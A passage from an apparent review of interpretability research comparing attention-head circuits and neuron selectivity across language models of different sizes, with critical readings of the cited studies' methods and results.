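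| Detecting the repeated name | S-inhibition heads | Induction and duplicate-token heads | Has an above-average score for either behaviour, confirmed by inspecting its attention | Generally above 50% |

The shares were this high in models from 160M to 2.8B parameters, so the algorithm found in the smallest accounts for much of what the larger ones do, though it may not account for everything. At the two earlier steps, up to about half of the measured effect can come from heads of no known type, so a larger model could run an additional procedure there without changing the score much. The test for heads that detect the repeated name is also lenient, because many heads will score above average on at least one of its two measures. The step that writes the answer pools two kinds of head, so one model could rely mainly on copying and another mainly on suppression with the same result.

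Tigges and colleagues found one difference between model sizes. Pythia-160M has no duplicate-token heads in its IOI circuit, while larger models do, so the smaller model detects the repeated name by the induction route alone. Copy-suppression heads perform the same operation in Pythia and GPT-2 small but have opposite effects on the task. In GPT-2 small, they lower the correct name's logit and hurt performance, while in Pythia they lower the wrong name's logit more and help.

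### The same algorithm with different heads

The algorithm can persist when the components change within one model. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which raises the logit of the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week, lost this behaviour late in training just as a head in the last layer was gaining it. Tigges and colleagues calculated the three shares at every snapshot of this model after the circuit had formed, and at about a third of the snapshots of the larger models. None of the shares shifted dramatically when heads changed roles. Self-repair might help keep performance steady during such changes, but Tigges and colleagues didn't test this.

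The attention heads in a circuit can change while the algorithm stays the same. If this happens between two checkpoints of one model, then finding different heads in a larger model is not evidence of a different algorithm.

### Circuits for rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues showed that searching the same model weights for circuits on the same task can yield different results. They sorted words into four bands by how often each occurs in Pythia's training text. Within each band, the most frequent words were about 3.5 times as common as the least frequent. To control for other differences, they used only lowercase words and gave all four bands the same distribution of word lengths, which left 703 words in each. A fifth condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency.

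Each sequence in the copying task had five random words, the target word, ten distractors and then the same five words again. Three ACDC runs per condition, each on newly generated sequences, produced 75 circuits from five Pythia models with between 70M and 1.4B parameters.

In the 70M model, 74% of edges appeared in the circuits for all five word-frequency bands, compared with 27% in the 1.4B model. This could mean that the larger model is more specialised, but repeated searches within one band also disagreed more in that model. Jaccard similarity measures overlap as the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. In the 1.4B model, it averaged 0.385 for two circuits from the same band and 0.366 for circuits from different bands. The gap is statistically reliable, but most of the disagreement between bands would have occurred without any difference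 in word frequency.

### The transfer test

To find out whether the differing edges do different work, Bayat Makou and colleagues added the edges specific to one condition to the core that all five circuits share, and summarised the gains in accuracy as

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition.

If the added edges were specialised, this ratio would be well below 1. The table gives the results, with the gains in percentage points.

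| Model | Edges shared by all five circuits | Shared core's accuracy relative to full circuit | Gain on own condition | Average gain on other conditions | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 74% | 71% | 12.2 | 9.9 | 81% |
| 160M | 51% | 67% | 30.4 | 28.2 | 93% |
| 410M | 36% | 53% | 45.0 | 43.4 | 96% |
| 1.0B | 39% | 45% | 51.3 | 48.5 | 94% |
| 1.4B | 27% | 14% | 75.6 | 73.3 | 97% |

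As the models grow, the circuits share fewer edges, but the edges they don't share transfer better, so the phantom specialisation increases. Adding the same number of random edges gained only 1 to 3 points.

They define the added edges as those found under only one condition, but their results don't fit that definition. In every model, the gain from the added edges on their own condition equals the entire difference in accuracy between the shared core and the full circuit. Yet they also report that edges found under only one condition account for almost none of that difference. The added edges therefore appear to be everything outside the core, including edges that two, three or four of the circuits share. If so, high transfer is less surprising, because many of the added edges also belong to the other circuits.

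Testing whole circuits across conditions is simpler and avoids this problem. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this, accuracy was only about 2 to 3 points higher on the condition a circuit came from than on the others. With EAP-IG, which selected largely different edges, the advantage never exceeded 4.6 points, and accuracy was sometimes higher on the other conditions.

These averages combine unequal results in the two directions. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on the two more common ones, but circuits from the common bands scored only 72% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the circuits for rarer words being larger and containing most of the edges in the others. On the agreement task, where circuits for rarer words are not consistently larger, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Still, some of the extra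 edges in the copying circuits seem to matter more for rarer words, which is a mild form of specialisation.

### What the circuits have in common

The edges that most of the circuits share provide stronger evidence for a common mechanism. In every model above 70M, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five circuits recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. These edges alone should do poorly if each band had its own mechanism. The stricter core, which keeps only edges that appear in all five circuits, does badly in the 1.4B model because the search often picks a different one of several workable edges.

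The strict core is also rich in the previous-token heads and induction heads that researchers already knew were responsible for copying. In the 1.4B model, it includes all 25 heads with the typical induction attention pattern. The core is rich in induction heads in every model above 70M, so copying seems to rely on the same algorithm across these sizes.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also replaced the residual stream at the final position with the one from a sequence in another band. In models with 160M or more parameters, the output switched to the other sequence's answer at least 94% of the time, almost the same rate as when both sequences came from the same band. This is weaker evidence, because the swap worked best late in the model, in the last layer for the 160M and 410M models. By then the stream already contains the answer, so a swap would transfer the answer however the model had computed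 it.

One effect of word frequency did grow with model size. Reading a prediction off the residual stream after each layer shows how early the model's answer settles. In all five models it settled later for rarer words, and the delay grew from about 6% of the model's depth at 70M parameters to 29% at 1.4B. The cause is unknown. The same edges can apparently serve both common and rare words even when the answer settles at different depths.

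### How far the negative result goes

A test that finds no specialisation is informative only if it can detect specialisation when it exists. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small four-layer transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy a word from the prompt or look up the answer in a table memorised during training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads after the first layer broke only the copying, while ablating the MLP blocks in those layers broke only the lookup.

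The method found two mechanisms in these six models. Circuits for different rules had a Jaccard similarity of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches under one rule, and transfer efficiency was about zero (−0.06). The mechanisms in this control are much more clearly separated than they are likely to be in a pretrained model, where two mechanisms may share heads and MLP blocks. The control shows that the test detects complete separation, but gives little evidence about whether it detects partial separation.

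On copying, a circuit's own band had a small but statistically significant advantage in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the corrupted inputs they used for ablation, because the advantage disappeared when they set the ablated activations to zero instead. But in the models with 410M or more parameters, zeroing was so destructive that the added edges gained less than half a point in any condition, leaving almost nothing to compare. With a gentler method, replacing activations with their averages, the advantage was again not significant, but transfer efficiency in the 1.4B model fell to 66%, so that model may still have a small amount of real specialisation.

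The agreement task gave similar results. Transfer efficiencies were 94% to 99%, and circuits had a significant advantage on their own band only in the 410M model. Bayat Makou and colleagues list further limits. They varied only word frequency, in one model family. The smallest advantage the copying test could reliably detect was 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. ACDC kept or removed each edge at all text positions at once, so the test would miss a difference between two bands that used the same edge at different positions.

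### From one model to two sizes

Each of these transfer tests used a single model. Researchers can't run the same test between models of different sizes, because an edge in Pythia-160M has no counterpart in Pythia-1.4B. But even within the 1.4B model, two searches with the same weights and task can return circuits that work equally well and share well under half of their edges. Finding a different or larger circuit in a bigger model therefore isn't enough to show that the model uses a different mechanism.

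A matching list of components doesn't prove that two models use the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite Franco and colleagues (2026), who traced IOI separately for each prompt and found that a name-mover head can keep its role while carrying different internal signals for differently worded prompts.

How closely two circuits match also depends on whether researchers test whole components (source-level evaluation) or only the selected edges (edge-level evaluation). The gap between the two results reaches 85 percentage points in the 1.4B model, where the core shared by all five copying circuits scores about 12% as a set of edges and about 97% as a set of components.

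Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend edge-level evaluation as the main measure because it reveals how many different sets of edges work. That is right for a claim about particular connections. But Tigges and colleagues make a coarser claim, that heads with certain roles pass information to one another in a certain order. Different edges can be compatible with that claim if the roles and their order stay the same.

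### More valid explanations in larger networks

Sometimes the usual experiments can't settle which mechanism a network uses. Researchers call an explanation non-identifiable if other explanations pass the same tests equally well. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied this in MLPs small enough to check every candidate explanation. They trained the MLPs on logical functions of a few bits and listed all the explanations that met the field's current criteria.

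Researchers tried to explain a network either by finding a circuit and then working out what its parts compute, or by proposing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network. Neither strategy gave a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the network's output without error, each circuit had several valid interpretations, and several algorithms matched the same network under intervention. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size.

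The two-bit problem shows how this can happen. A very small network may have room for only one of the two procedures. A larger one could contain both, wired so that either can solve the problem when a researcher switches off the other. A search that stops at one working circuit will find only one of them, and small details of the method or data may determine which.

If a large model has many more valid circuits than a small one, a search in the large model is less likely to find the counterpart of the small model's circuit, even when that counterpart exists. If the search misses it, the two models will appear to use different mechanisms. Testing for a known algorithm can instead make different mechanisms look the same, because a large model may pass the test for that algorithm and for several others.

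Nobody can list every valid explanation in a language model, so we don't know how far the result carries over. Bayat Makou and colleagues take their 75 circuits as a sign that it carries over to models of up to 1.4B parameters. Their evidence supports the claims that ACDC is unstable from run to run and that several small circuits can do the same job. They didn't ablate several circuits together, so it remains open whether the model runs several independent pathways at once.

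### Comparing numbers in three model families

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, compared circuits across model sizes and families. They asked six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", and each model got at least 98% right. They corrupted each question by swapping its two numbers. They patched the output of one head at a time from the clean run into the corrupted run and measured how much of the original logit difference returned, on a scale where 1 is complete recovery.

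The table shows the strongest heads. Depth is the layer number of the strongest head divided by the number of layers, and the last column is that head's effect divided by the total effect of the ten strongest heads.

| Model | Depth of strongest head | Effect of strongest head | Effect of next head | Strongest head's share of top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 61% | 0.32 | 0.28 | 21% |
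| Qwen2.5-3B | 67% | 0.37 | 0.20 | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 0.33 | 0.17 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64% | 0.22 | 0.13 | 21% |
| Llama 3 8B | 47% | 0.23 | 0.09 | 34% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60% | 0.08 | 0.07 | 16% |

In the four Qwen models, the strongest heads are about two thirds of the way through the model and appear to create the "greater than" signal. Bhardia and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the directions along which activations vary most. Along these directions, "Yes" and "No" prompts were separated in the strongest heads' outputs but not in the input to their layer. Pushing a head's output along its main direction shifted the model's answer and often reversed it.

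In Llama 3 8B, the answers separated from layer 13, before the strongest head in layer 15. In Gemma 2 9B, they partly separated from layer 18, before the strongest head in layer 25. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that these heads amplify an existing signal and that the computation is spread over many components. The head scores support this for Gemma, whose strongest head restores only 8% of the logit difference, but not for Llama, whose strongest head stands out from the rest more clearly than Qwen2.5-7B's does. The case for Llama therefore depends on the signal appearing early. But principal component analysis can miss a signal that accounts for little of the variation, so the signal could be present early in the Qwen models too.

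The evidence for shared wiring within the Qwen family also comes mainly from the two smallest models. Bhardia and colleagues traced connections between heads by path patching and found that in the 1.7B and 3B models a single earlier head feeds the two strongest heads. The strongest connections they list have effects of 0.40 and 0.15 in those models, but only 0.02 in the 4B model and 0.06 in the 7B model.

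None of this establishes an effect of size. Llama and Gemma are the two largest models in the study, but they also come from other developers and are instruction-tuned. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B are close in size, so the contrast between them more likely reflects design or training. Within Qwen, the strongest head's share of the top ten falls from 43% to 21% between the two Qwen2.5 models but rises from 21% to 32% between the two Qwen3 models.

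### Differences between models of the same size

Before attributing a difference to size, researchers need to know how much two models of the same size differ. Trott measured this for a simple behaviour, attention from each token to the one just before it. The models were Pythia-14M, 70M, 160M and 410M, each of which developers had trained nine times from different random starting weights, or seeds. For a sentence of n tokens, the score of head h is

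R(h) = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ A(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to n,

where A(i, i − 1) is the proportion of attention that the head directs from token i to the previous token. Trott calculated it on ten English stories at 16 points in training.

In all four sizes, heads with a high score emerged at about the same point in training, after roughly 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to every seed of every size explained 95% of the variance in the highest score. The heads' positions varied more between seeds, and especially between sizes. If changing only the seed can move a function to a different depth, a difference in depth between a small model and a large one is weak evidence of a different mechanism.

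Size did have a systematic effect on development, with previous-token attention beginning earlier, rising faster and reaching a higher peak in larger models. Part of this may be due to the number of heads, because Trott tracked the highest-scoring head in each model. Pythia-14M has 24 heads and Pythia-410M has 384, and the highest of 384 scores will tend to exceed the highest of 24 even if the heads in both models are equally likely to specialise. Trott also notes that the scores describe where heads attend and that only an intervention could show what the heads do for the model.

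The circuit comparisons within Pythia have no such baseline. Tigges et al. and Bayat Makou et al. each used one trained model per size, and the three extractions in the copying study varied the text but not the starting weights. Without models trained from other seeds, it is hard to tell whether the missing duplicate-token heads are typical of 160M models or specific to this one.

### Tasks that small models can already do

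Nearly all of these comparisons use tasks that the small models have mastered. On Tigges and colleagues' four tasks, every model except Pythia-70M performed about equally well by the end of training. In the copying study, every model above 70M got at least 92.9% right, and all six models in the number-comparison study were close to perfect. Differences in skill therefore can't explain differences between circuits, but the comparisons provide little evidence about capabilities that appear only with scale.

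Simple tasks may also make models of different sizes more likely to use the same mechanism. There are few sensible ways to copy a word or pick the name that occurred only once, so models of any size might learn the same one. Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that tasks too hard for small models, with their wider range of solutions, would show different trends. But when only the large model can do a task, the small model has no circuit to compare. A useful test would need a task with several workable procedures and at least two model sizes that can do it well. Both models would have to be large, so the test would be expensive.

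## Attention heads with a known function, followed across sizes

Researchers can test whether a larger model has more heads of the same kind, which a node count can't show, by scoring every head on one job and counting the heads that pass in models of different sizes. They have done this for heads that continue a repeated sequence and heads that copy facts from long documents. In these counts, about 1% to 6% of a model's heads pass, and the share doesn't clearly rise or fall with size.

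### How an induction head works

Suppose a text mentions "Dr Green", continues for a page and then reaches "Dr" again. An induction head raises the probability of "Green". It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, and together they work in three steps:

1. At "Green", the previous-token head attends to "Dr" and writes into the residual stream that the preceding token was "Dr".
2. At the second "Dr", the induction head compares a query vector from that position with a key vector from every earlier position, and attends most where the two match. The information from step 1 makes the key at "Green" match.
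3. The induction head copies "Green" to the output, which raises its logit.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, had first found such pairs in two-layer models without MLP blocks. Analysing the weights is much harder in large models with MLP blocks, so they defined induction heads by behaviour, as heads that continue a repeated sequence. They argued that these heads also play a major role in in-context learning generally, meaning the use of earlier text in a prompt to improve later predictions. This definition can be applied to models of any size, but the heads that meet it in a large model may not work by the same steps as those in a small one.

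### Induction heads from 124M to 1B parameters

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) counted induction heads in several models with the same test. The test uses 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Each sequence contains a random pair A B once and ends with a second A. The score, called selectivity, is a head's attention from the last A to B, divided by a baseline for the other positions. The published formula uses an even spread of attention as the baseline, which would cap the score at 255. Xu reports scores in the thousands and above, so the baseline must be the average attention that the other positions actually get. On that reading, a head reaches Xu's threshold of 50 when about 16% of its attention goes to B.

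Xu then ablated all the induction heads in each model at the same time and measured how often the model still predicted B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative MLP blocks in each layer and uses only a few of them for each token. About 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters are active at a time.

| Model | Heads | Induction heads | Share of heads | Accuracy before ablation | Accuracy after |
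|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 type, 124M | 144 | 3–6 | 2.1–4.2% | 16.1% | 0.85% |
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 11 | 2.9% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Pythia-1.0B | 128 | 3 | 2.3% | 4.05% | 0.25% |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 3 | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.05% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 256 | 4 | 1.6% | 4.8% | 0.0% |

The criterion differs slightly between rows. For the 124M model, the count depends on the threshold. The ablation of that model removed six heads that Xu had ranked by a different measure, and three of them turned out to be previous-token heads. The models also come from four training pipelines.

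Xu concludes that the number of induction heads grows more slowly than the total number of heads, but the two Pythia models in the table don't support this. Pythia-410M has three times as many heads as Pythia-1.0B and nearly four times as many induction heads. Its heads are a quarter as wide, so the two models devote almost the same total width to induction, with 704 dimensions across 11 heads in Pythia-410M and 768 across three in Pythia-1.0B. Growth looks slow because induction heads make up a low share of the heads in OLMo and OLMoE, which differ from Pythia in design and training data.

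How concentrated induction is within Pythia also follows the number of heads more closely than the number of parameters. In the 160M model, which has 144 heads, ablating two heads removed 99% of the accuracy. In the 410M model, ablating three removed only 77%, ablating eight removed 97%, and all 11 were needed to remove the rest. In the 1.0B model, ablating three removed 94%. Induction is therefore most distributed in the 410M model, which has the most heads of the three, and the copying circuit also has the most edges there.

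The number of induction heads counted depends as much on the threshold as on the model. In Pythia-1.0B, lowering the threshold from 50 to 30 raises the count from three to six, and lowering it to 10 gives 11, the number at which accuracy reaches zero. In OLMo 1B, two heads score above 100 and account for 95% of the effect, and adding weaker heads changes little. The two models are about the same size, so size can't explain the difference in how induction is spread over their heads.

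Accuracy was very low before the ablation, so the percentage drops make the results look stronger than they are. OLMo 1B got about 20 of the 2,000 sequences right before the ablation and one afterwards. As a control, Xu ablated the same number of random heads in the same layers, and in OLMoE this also cut accuracy, from 4.8% to 1.3%. In Pythia-1.0B, ablating one random set of 11 heads raised accuracy from 4% to 36%, and Xu ran follow-up tests but didn't find the cause. Ablating eight other random sets gave an average accuracy of 8%.

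The counts also cover only the second step of induction, and previous-token heads carry out the first. At a threshold of 100, Xu found eight previous-token heads in Pythia-1.0B, nine in OLMo 1B and eight in OLMoE. Ablating them reduced induction accuracy to between 0% and 0.3%. None of the eight in Pythia-1.0B is also an induction head, so the two steps together use 11 of its 128 heads, or 9%.

The number of heads selected can also differ between training runs of the same model. Xu trained a 51M model with 128 heads six times from different random starting weights, on a task in which it had to recall a codeword from earlier in the text. The method selected between four and six heads per run. These were all in the first layer in one run and all in the last three layers in the other five. The method could also miss heads that affected accuracy. In one of the later-layer runs, ablating the four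 selected heads reduced accuracy from 53% to 27%, while instead ablating four unselected heads in the first layer reduced it to 25%.

Xu also reports that 17% to 19% of heads have a recognisable function, regardless of model size. The method accounts for much of this consistency. Xu ranked heads by how much their outputs varied with the input, then classified only the top 30 of 144 heads in two models and the top 80 of 384 in Pythia-410M. Both cut-offs equal 20.8% of the heads, so no model could have exceeded that figure. The models also differ in size by a factor of only 3.3, from 124M to 410M parameters. A separate count of heads with more induction selectivity than expected by chance gave 18% in Pythia-160M and 19% in Pythia-410M, but 26% in Pythia-1.0B, 5% in OLMo 1B and 27% in OLMoE.

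### Successor heads from 31M to 12B

Successor heads turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "2" into "3". *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) found them in models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models. This range is much wider than Xu's.

They scored heads from the weights alone. They embedded a token t, passed it through the model's first MLP block and then through one head, and converted the result into logits:

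logits = W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E(t)).

Here W_E is the embedding, W_OV is the matrix that determines what the head writes when it attends to a position, and W_U converts the residual stream to logits. A head is correct on "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets a higher logit than any other day. Gould and colleagues repeated this test for numbers, months, letters and other series, and called a head a successor head if it was correct on more than half of the tokens. A head with random outputs would be correct on about one in seven days and one in 200 numbers, so a score above one half is very unlikely to be chance.

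This is good evidence that the same function exists in models of very different sizes, but it doesn't show how many heads perform it, because Gould and colleagues compared the highest score in each model and didn't count the heads that qualified. Models with more heads also have more chances at a high score, as with Trott's previous-token scores.

"Successor Heads: Recurring, Interpretable Attention Heads In The Wild" closely examined the highest-scoring successor head in Pythia-1.4B. The head's input contained features for a number's last digit, so "2", "32" and "February" shared a feature. Replacing one digit feature with another changed the head's answer to match in 89% of the cases tried for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. These figures exclude replacements with a lower digit, which usually failed because the head favours later items in a series.

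The head also has other functions. Gould and colleagues ran the model on 128 random passages from its training text and looked at where ablating the head made predictions worse. Incrementing accounted for only 38% of the loss that the head prevented. The head also helped to complete acronyms, to predict later but not adjacent items in a series, and occasionally to copy earlier words. A head can therefore score high on a test for one function even when much of its effect comes from others. If larger models have room to separate their features, as Elhage and colleagues suggest, succession and acronyms should end up in separate heads in the 12B model. Repeating the ablation analysis on ordinary text with models of several sizes would test this.

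### Retrieval heads in 6B to 34B models

*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used larger models and a more practical task, the needle-in-a-haystack test. Researchers hide a sentence in a long, unrelated text and ask the model a question that only this sentence answers. One such sentence recommends eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best activity in San Francisco.

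A head copies a token if the model generates a token from the hidden sentence while the head attends most strongly to that same token in the text. The retrieval score of a head is

retrieval score = number of the sentence's tokens that the head copies / number of tokens in the sentence.

Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. In all the models, about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, while 45% to 73% scored exactly zero. The models included two sizes each of Llama-2 (7B and 13B) and Yi (6B and 34B).

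If the share stays about the same, the number of retrieval heads must grow with the model. Yi-6B has 1,024 heads and Yi-34B has 3,360, so a share of 3% to 6% means roughly 30 to 60 retrieval heads in the smaller model and 100 to 200 in the larger. We would expect this growth from Tigges and colleagues' node counts. However, the share could halve or double between two sizes and still fall within the 3% to 6% range.

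Some retrieval heads copy from the hidden sentence in every test, while others copy only certain parts, such as the words about the sandwich or the park. Llama-2-7B had 12 retrieval heads that were always active and Yi-6B had 36, although the two models are similar in size and have the same total number of attention heads.

When Wu and colleagues ablated the strongest heads, the remaining ones often retrieved only part of the sentence. Ablating more led the models to invent an answer. Ablating the top 50 brought every model they tested below 50 on the test, while ablating random heads had much less effect. But 50 heads are about 5% of Yi-6B's heads and 1.5% of Yi-34B's, so ablating a fixed number is a different intervention at each size.

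Retrieval heads seem to copy information from the prompt, an operation that many tasks need. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, ablating them reduced performance on questions about supplied news articles and on problems that the model solved step by step, but had little effect when the model answered directly from memory. This is a form of causal specificity, but to the group of tasks that copy from the prompt rather than to a single task.

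Wu and colleagues also compared the scores of heads with the same number in different models. The scores correlated above 0.8 between a base model and its further-trained versions, so further training largely preserves the heads. The correlation was below 0.1 between model families, but this is uninformative because head numbers don't correspond between separately trained models. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) uses the score as the starting point for improving long-context models.

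### Function-vector heads

A prompt can also show a task through examples, such as several countries each followed by its capital. Function-vector heads carry information about which task the examples show. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found that in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the heads with the largest causal effect attend mostly to the answers in the examples. This resembles induction, but some of these heads did not show the induction pattern on random repeated tokens.

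Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in models including seven Pythia sizes from 70M to 6.9B and two sizes of GPT-2. They found that the two kinds of head are distinct but correlated. A head that passes the induction test may therefore contribute to in-context learning partly through another mechanism, so a change with model size in the number of heads that pass could reflect a change in the mix of mechanisms.

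Comparing the importance of these heads across sizes also requires choosing whether to ablate the same number of heads in each model or the same share. The Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt list have between 48 and 1,024 heads, so ablating 20 removes 42% of the heads in the 70M model but 2% in the 6.9B model. Within two pairs of models, a fixed number is also a fixed share, because the 410M and 1.4B models both have 384 heads and the 2.8B and 6.9B models both have 1,024.

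### Choosing a letter in Chinchilla 70B

All these functions exist in fairly small models. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) examines how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers of 64 heads, picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question, but the smaller models studied from the same family lack this function.

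On MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions, the 70B model chose the right letter 68% of the time. The 1B and 7B models scored 25% and 26%, about what guessing would give. The 7B model scored 32% when the researchers used the text of the answers instead of the letters, so it had some of the knowledge but couldn't turn it into a letter. To confirm this, they wrote questions that needed no knowledge and only asked which option matched a given word. The smaller models answered these with A, B, C or D, but again only the 70B model chose the right letter more often than chance.

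To find the components that write the answer, Lieberum and colleagues measured what each head and MLP block adds directly to the logits. For a component with output f(p) on prompt p, the direct effect on the letters is

Δ(p) = W_U f(p) / RMS(p),

where W_U here covers only the four letters and RMS(p) is the size of the final residual stream. They subtracted the average over the four letters, so that a component counted only if it favoured the correct one, and averaged over 128 questions from six topics on which the model did well.

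Forty-five components accounted for 80% of the positive direct effects. Of these, 32 were attention heads (0.6% of the model's 5,120) and 13 were MLP blocks (16% of its 80). When the researchers patched all 45 from one question into another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer, so these components carry most of the information about the choice. But they are only the end of the circuit. One of the heads with the largest total effects had a small direct effect because it worked through other heads.

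The 32 heads fell into four loose groups. "Correct letter" heads attended to the letter of the right answer and copied it to the output. "Single letter" heads mostly attended to one fixed letter, whatever the answer was. "Uniform" heads attended to all four letters. "Amplification" heads, late in the model, seemed to strengthen an existing signal. Earlier heads, called content gatherers, attended to the text of the right answer and passed on information that the correct letter heads used to find its letter.

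In this one large model, the same output therefore depends on heads that follow a general procedure and on much more specialised heads and MLP blocks. Most of the 13 MLP blocks contributed strongly for only one or two letters.

### What the correct letter heads represent

Lieberum and colleagues next asked what information the correct letter heads use. On 1,024 questions, they collected each head's query at the end of the prompt and its keys at the four letters. They subtracted the averages and used singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the queries and keys varied most. Three directions captured 65% to 80% of the variance. The heads have 128 dimensions, but restricting their queries and keys to these three didn't reduce performance. The keys for the four letters formed a tetrahedron, and the queries pointed towards the corner for the right answer.

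This compression is less surprising given that the averages of four groups always fit in three dimensions once the overall average is removed. A head that only had to tell four letters apart would therefore never need more than three. The result shows that the heads did little else on these questions, but they may be more complex on other inputs.

The three directions seem to encode partly an item's place in the list, such as "second item", and partly the specific letters A to D. Changing the punctuation or removing the introduction to the question made no significant difference. If the directions encoded only position, as the researchers suspected, changing the labels shouldn't matter either. But with random capital letters as labels, the three directions recovered only a third to a half of the effect on the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, the whole model did badly and the correct letter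 heads hardly attended to the labels.

Lieberum and colleagues showed that these methods can run on a 70B model, but their study can't show whether the model's circuit is larger or more specialised than a small model's. They suggest that the ability to answer multiple-choice questions appeared only at 70B because such questions were rare in the training data, not because the task is hard. Results from newer models fit this explanation. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested five models of 2.6 to 4 billion parameters on simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and all of them got at least 98% right. Researchers could now look for correct-letter heads in small and large models from the same family.

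### Whether the components serve one task

A head with a recognisable function may still take part in many tasks. Li and Subramani report that Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found this kind of overlap in GPT-2 Medium (345 million parameters), where 78% of the attention heads in the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) were also in the circuit for a task about coloured objects. Both tasks involve selecting an item from the prompt, so a shared algorithm is plausible. The overlap would also be high if both circuits contained heads needed for nearly every task.

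Li and Subramani tested for that possibility with six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of its examples. They did this with both EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), another gradient-based method, and repeated it with individual MLP neurons instead of whole components.

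They measured consistency as the share of each example's circuit that belonged to the task's circuit. For specificity, they compared the damage from ablating a task's own circuit with the damage from ablating the other tasks' circuits:

specificity gap = drop in accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit − average drop from ablating the other five.

| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
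|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of whole components were consistent but barely specific to their tasks. Ablating the addition circuit harmed an unrelated task about as much as ablating that task's own circuit did. Circuits of neurons were much more specific, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits of SAE features behaved much like circuits of neurons.

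These results weaken the case for a shared algorithm in GPT-2 Medium. The EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56. If the circuits are the same size, each shares about 72% of its components with the other, close to the 78% for IOI and coloured objects. The comparison is loose because the 78% covers only attention heads and comes from a different model and method, but it shows that a high overlap should be compared with a baseline from unrelated tasks.

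The low specificity reflects MLP blocks more than attention heads. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. In the two Gemma models, more than 93% of the EAP-IG circuit components were MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, and a circuit containing 10% of its 234 components has 23. Two circuits made entirely of MLP blocks would therefore share at least 20 of them, whatever the tasks were. Qwen3-4B has 1,188 components and only 36 MLP blocks, so at least two thirds of each example's circuit must be attention heads, which leaves more room for tasks to differ. If models of different sizes were compared using the same 10%, specificity could therefore change only because the ratio of heads to MLP blocks changed.

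The choice of method also had a large effect. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.23, less than half the similarity between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. The conclusion that whole components aren't specific held with both methods and when Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

Neither study permits a conclusion about scale. The 78% comes from one model, and Li and Subramani's five models have only three sizes, each from a different developer. Li and Subramani say the pattern may persist or disappear above 4B parameters, where a model might have room for circuits that are both stable and distinct. The GPT-2 family would allow a first test because its four sizes were trained similarly. Researchers could measure the overlap between IOI and coloured objects at each size that can do both tasks, and compare it with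 the overlap between IOI and an unrelated task.

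## Whether neurons become more selective in larger models

Li and Subramani found that circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks than circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks. Neurons are also the most numerous components of a transformer. Pythia-70M has about 12,000 and Pythia-6.9B has about 524,000, so each neuron in the larger model could have a narrower function. If so, the larger model's neurons should be more selective, though only ablation can show whether they are also more causally specific.

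A neuron that closely tracks a property is not always one that the model relies on. In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested two models, T5 and Switch Transformer, on 576 yes-or-no problems, such as telling apart two senses of a word. They scored each neuron by how well its activation predicted the right answer. They also studied groups of neurons, which are built into Switch Transformer and which they formed in T5 after training. Perturbing the 3% of groups most closely linked to a function brought performance close to guessing, and did more damage than perturbing the same number of neurons with the best individual scores.

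### What limited capacity predicts

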